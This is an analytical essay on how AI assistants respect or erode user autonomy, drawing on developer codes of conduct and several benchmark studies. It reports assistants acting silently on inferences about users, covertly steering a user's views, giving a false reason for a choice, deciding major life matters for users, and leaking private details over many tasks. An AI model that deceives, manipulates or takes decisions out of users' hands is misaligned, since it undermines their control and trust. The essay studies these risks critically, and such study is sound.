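In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Carina Prunkl distinguishes two parts of autonomy, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own and not the product of manipulation. Agency means that she can act on those values because she has real options and control over her choices. We call agency "control" here because "agent" in this field usually means software.

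A person can have control over a decision without acting on values that are fully their own, or the reverse. If Clara is pregnant and wants to eat safely, a menu that omits liver without telling her fits her values, but the assistant has made a decision that she didn't know existed. Ben had the opposite problem, because he controlled the advertising setting but the company had partly shaped his wish to share his data.

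Neither offering more choices nor giving people what they would want is therefore enough on its own to respect autonomy. Which matters more depends on the decision. Few people want control over every ingredient, and Clara would probably rather be given a good menu than fill out a questionnaire. But she would have a serious complaint if the assistant put the news of her pregnancy in an email to her employer for her, even if it had correctly predicted that she would tell him this month.

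Keeping control of a decision takes effort, and people can give it up voluntarily. If someone asks an assistant whether to leave her husband and does whatever it recommends, her decision may rest on the model's values, or on how she described her marriage that evening, even though she chose freely at every step. The assistant could help her while leaving more of the reasoning to her by asking what she wants from the marriage.

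### Help that nobody asked for

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without her agreement, for her own good. Leaving liver off someone's menu for her own good, without asking her, is a very mild case. Philosophers and economists often call paternalism "soft" if the person can still easily choose otherwise. A reminder to go to bed is soft in this sense, but a computer that locks itself at midnight is not.

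*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study that presented 305 participants with 23 everyday scenarios in which assistants took the initiative to different degrees. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely by themselves, though they did not always see such actions as reducing their autonomy.

Prunkl's distinction offers one explanation. If an assistant does something a person would have chosen anyway, she may not feel that it threatens her values, but she can still object that she wanted to make the choice herself. Participants may also have resisted for reasons unrelated to autonomy, such as a fear that the assistant would make mistakes. Even if users rarely report feeling less autonomous, a company should not conclude that its assistant respects their autonomy. People are especially unlikely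 to report interference they never noticed, and silent use of an inference is designed to go unnoticed.

Even if most people accept a practice, that doesn't settle whether an assistant may use it with a particular person. Most people might welcome a warning about eating liver, while someone recovering from an eating disorder might badly want an assistant to stop commenting on her food. A user can solve much of this problem by telling the assistant once how she wants it to handle guesses about her health. The assistant could suggest this the first time such a guess affects an answer, so that she makes one decision instead of dozens.

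### Guessing a user's age

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, in order to protect them. The estimate is based on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, and patterns in how they use it. If the estimate indicates that the user may be a minor, ChatGPT applies stricter settings that reduce exposure to content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and unhealthy dieting. OpenAI said it would default to these settings when it was not confident of someone's age. Users can check in their account settings whether the restrictions apply to them, and adults can have them lifted by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

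The age estimate can affect advice as well as content. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Under these principles, the assistant should intervene early when it sees credible risks and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. An update in August 2026 clarified what kinds of relationship an assistant may have with a teenager. An adult whom the system mistakes for a 16-year-old could therefore get a noticeably different conversation about a violent partner, for example.

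There is a good case for ChatGPT inferring users' ages. Teenagers have an obvious reason to lie if it asks their age, and younger users may lack the capacity to consent to some of the risks. OpenAI announced the practice and gave people a way to challenge the result, which makes it much more open than changing users' options without telling them.

Critics object to the errors and to what users must do to correct them. Suppose that 5% of users are minors, and that the system flags 90% of them along with 5% of adults (all three figures are invented). Out of 10,000 users, it flags 450 of the 500 minors and 475 of the 9,500 adults. More than half of the people it restricts are adults, even though it classifies about 95% of all users correctly. Each of those adults must accept the restrictions or send a picture of their face to a company they have never dealt with. Stricter flagging would catch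 some of the 50 missed minors but would also restrict more adults.

In September 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI might ask for identity documents in some cases or countries. He acknowledged that this would compromise adults' privacy but considered it worthwhile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has long opposed online age checks, partly because they make it harder for adults to read and speak anonymously. The system also has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the minority who need protection.

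Anthropic takes a different approach when a user's age is in doubt, in part because its consumer service is only for adults. In its written guidance, it tells its model Claude to adjust if there are signs that a user is a minor, but not to assume this from inconclusive evidence. OpenAI's default protects more teenagers but also treats more adults as minors. OpenAI has the stronger reason for caution because it admits users from the age of 13. That caution is easier to justify for sexual role play than for frank medical information, which a teenager may need as much as an adult.

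### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's guidance is in *Claude's constitution*, a long document that the company published in January 2026 and uses in training. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it last updated in August 2026. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the company's own MAI models, is still a draft and opened for six weeks of public consultation on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, gives the code's length as 37 pages.

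All three companies want their models to leave decisions to people, but for different reasons. Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make their own decisions about their lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, such as a solo winter climb, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy, though it can still express concern.

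*Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains that the company wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of its own rules and the instructions of developers and users, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". In September 2025, OpenAI had added a rule that compares agents to consultants working under an agreed contract. Agents may act only within limits that the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted, including limits on costs and on the smaller goals they pursue along the way.

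Microsoft puts the most weight on control. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, the company's draft code requires models to stay strictly within the requested bounds and forbids them to expand their goals. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, adds that long-running work must have an agreed stopping point, after which a model needs new authorisation to continue. A model must also fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. The draft ranks the code first, the policies of operators (the businesses and individuals that build products on the models) second, and users' preferences third.

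That order would worry Ben, whose company instructed his assistant to influence him secretly. But all three companies limit what operators can do. Anthropic lets them restrict and customise Claude, but not turn it against the basic interests of the users it is talking to. OpenAI has a top level of rules that no instruction in a conversation can override, and its *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation at scale or to undermine human autonomy. Microsoft's draft includes deception among the red lines that neither operators nor users can change. The secret campaign to influence Ben would be hard to reconcile with any of these rules, provided the company that wrote them also follows them when it gives its own instructions.

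Anthropic's constitution offers the most useful test for hidden influence. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, something has probably gone wrong. Ben's assistant clearly fails this test, but Clara's may pass, since it could easily explain why it left out liver if she asked. At a minimum, an assistant that acts on an inference without saying so must give the true reason if the user asks. If Clara asks why there is no liver on the menu and the assistant replies that liver is hard to find in the shops, it has deceived her, even if it meant well.

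The companies have said less about what a model may conclude about the person it is talking to. Anthropic lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, and OpenAI commits to protecting people's privacy in their interactions with AI. These commitments are too general to determine whether an assistant should mention a possible pregnancy. Gibson's summary of Microsoft's draft includes no provision on inferences about users. Microsoft has a more specific rule for its customers in its *AI code of conduct*, which restricts businesses using its AI services from inferring sensitive information about people without explicit consent.

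Microsoft's draft affects inference indirectly, because it requires models to keep their reasoning visible. If Clara can open the reasoning behind her menu and read that she may be pregnant, the assistant has not used the inference in secret. But anyone who borrows her laptop or audits the model's records can read it too, so a rule meant to keep models honest can expose a sensitive guess to more people. An assistant could reduce this problem by reasoning about liver and pregnancy in general terms, as long as that is how it actually chose the menu.

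None of these documents guarantees how a model behaves. Anthropic warns in the constitution that Claude may not always live up to it, and promises to report gaps between its intentions and Claude's conduct. It repeats the warning in *Claude's new constitution*, its announcement of the document, but argues that explaining its reasons at length makes training more likely to produce good values. Microsoft does not yet train on its draft. According to Hennis, a revised version will follow towards the end of the year and guide development from 2027.

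### Do models support people's own decisions?

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested 20 models on six kinds of behaviour they consider supportive of human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting in their environment. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 varied, good-quality ones. Another OpenAI model, o3, then graded each model's replies, starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list.

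| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out something crucial | 12.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 30.7% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, for example as a partner or financial adviser | 37.2% |
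| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Wants to follow a very unusual value | 41.6% |

Models did worst at asking questions. Twelve of the 20 scored below 10%, and only one, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked consistently. It scored 66.9%, but its score fell with almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit.

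A low score here is not always a fault. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that an experienced user may know her request is vague and prefer a good guess to a question. Each test also consisted of one message and one reply, so most models had no indication that the conversation would continue. A model that scored 100% could also tire people out with questions. Clara needs an assistant that asks about isotretinoin but not about dinner, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can judge which questions are worth asking.

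The results on important decisions are more troubling. The models typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action, even though the user had said she would act on it. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7%, compared with 21.2% for OpenAI's, and GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. The imaginary users had pressed for an answer, for example by describing how stressed they were. A model that has only a few sentences about a person's life is badly placed to tell her to quit her job, even if one could argue that respecting her autonomy includes respecting her request for an answer. It can help her think through the decision without making it for her.

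Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but did worst at accepting users' unusual values, scoring 23.3% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. In these tests, a user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money and ask for help with a decision on that basis. Steering her back towards the money counted as manipulation, which is a strong word for openly pointing out that a choice will be expensive. Still, a model that often pushes back will catch more mistakes but also nag more people whose values are merely strange. Prunkl's two senses of autonomy help to separate these cases. A user who has the facts wrong needs information before she can act on her own values, while someone who knows the cost and still prefers palindromes is already acting on hers.

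The grades seem fairly sound. For comparison, 468 people judged 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the people's average, while individuals scored 0.32 against the average of the others. Agreement was highest on important decisions and lowest on encouraging learning, where it is hard to say what counts. But the benchmark is weak evidence of how today's assistants behave, because all the users were imaginary and the models are now old. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's removal for August.

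In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for replies that risked distorting a user's view of reality, replacing their values with someone else's, or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common in personal areas such as relationships. In some, Claude wrote entire messages to partners or relatives that users seem to have sent word for word.

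One in a thousand is a low rate, but hundreds of millions of people use assistants every week, so it would amount to a great many conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that the risk had grown over time and that users rated the riskier conversations more highly. Developers who train a model on such ratings may teach it to take over decisions that people would do better to make themselves. The study measured risk rather than harm, because the researchers did not follow up on what users did next.

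Developers can change how an assistant behaves when they target a specific habit. In March 2026 OpenAI updated one of its models to cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which tempt people to keep chatting. That month it also released a model that can present a plan before it finishes its work, so users can redirect it partway through. Both changes give users a little more control, although OpenAI described them mainly as improvements in style and efficiency.

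### Can models keep information in its setting?

An assistant that remembers Clara's possible pregnancy also has to judge when to withhold that information. It should include the pregnancy in a question to a dietitian but not in a message to her landlord. Monteiro and colleagues note that language models make these judgments poorly without guidance, and do better when prompted to reason step by step about the type of information, the recipient and the other parameters of contextual integrity.

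In *CIMemories* (2025), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether models that remember a user's personal details share only those appropriate to a task. They invented users with more than 100 personal details each, then gave models tasks for which some details were necessary and others inappropriate to share. The worst models disclosed up to 69% of the details they should have withheld. Models that withheld more of these details often also left out information the recipient needed.

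OpenAI's GPT-5 had wrongly disclosed only 0.1% of the details after one task, but 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. Small risks add up because a single disclosure is enough to reveal a secret. Suppose an assistant has a 1 in 500 chance of revealing Clara's pregnancy in each message it writes for her, independent of the other messages. Over 200 messages, the chance that it reveals the pregnancy at least once is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%.

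Even when told to protect users' privacy, the models tended to share everything or nothing, though the task called for telling the dietitian and the landlord different things. People face a similar limitation when a permission button only lets them allow or refuse everything. Making a model more cautious does not necessarily make it better at judging what to share with whom.

Training seems to help assistants share only the information a task requires. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Guangchen Lan and colleagues first had models reason about what a task required them to share, then trained them on only about 700 artificial examples, rewarding answers that included the necessary details and left out the rest. The trained models disclosed much less inappropriate information and remained about as good at their tasks. The improvement also carried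 over to PrivacyLens, a separate test in which assistants use tools and send messages for people.

Encouragingly, a small number of examples made a difference, which suggests that models already know many of the relevant norms and mainly need to apply them. But artificial examples tend to have clear answers, whereas reasonable people disagree about cases such as whether an assistant should tell Clara's husband, who shares her account, why there is no wine on the shopping list. Both studies also concern details the model already has, so they don't test whether an assistant knows when to avoid drawing an inference, or how to raise one tactfully with the person it concerns.

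### What the assistant does not control

Suppose Clara's assistant does everything well. It gives her the fact about liver, asks about isotretinoin, and leaves her health out of the email. The company that provides the assistant still has her questions about salmon, coffee and sleep. Another program could use them tonight to select advertisements for prams, and a better model could analyze them again in three years.

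Rules for a model's behaviour do not cover these other uses. Hennis points out that Microsoft's code applies to the model, not the product around it, and does not change anyone's legal or contractual obligations. Likewise, ChatGPT's age-estimation system runs outside the conversation, regardless of what the assistant would have concluded or said. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would also use those estimates to avoid showing advertisements to accounts it believes belong to minors. This second use is welcome, but the company decided on it, and the assistant would have had no say if the company had chosen a worse one.

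This limits what an assistant can honestly promise. If Clara writes "please forget I asked about that", the assistant may be able to delete a stored memory, but probably not the provider's copy of the conversation. It should explain this and tell her where to find the setting that deletes the chat. OpenAI's August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and this limit matters especially to someone who has just revealed a secret by accident. If the assistant doesn't know how long its provider keeps conversations, it should say so rather than reassure her with a guess.

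A tactful assistant could even leave Clara worse off. A person's tact in conversation is fair evidence that they will be discreet afterwards, because a friend who knows not to mention a pregnancy at dinner usually won't repeat it at work. But an assistant's tact comes from the model, while the company decides what happens to the information afterwards. The better the assistant behaves, the more Clara is likely to confide in it, and the more information her provider will hold if it later changes its terms.
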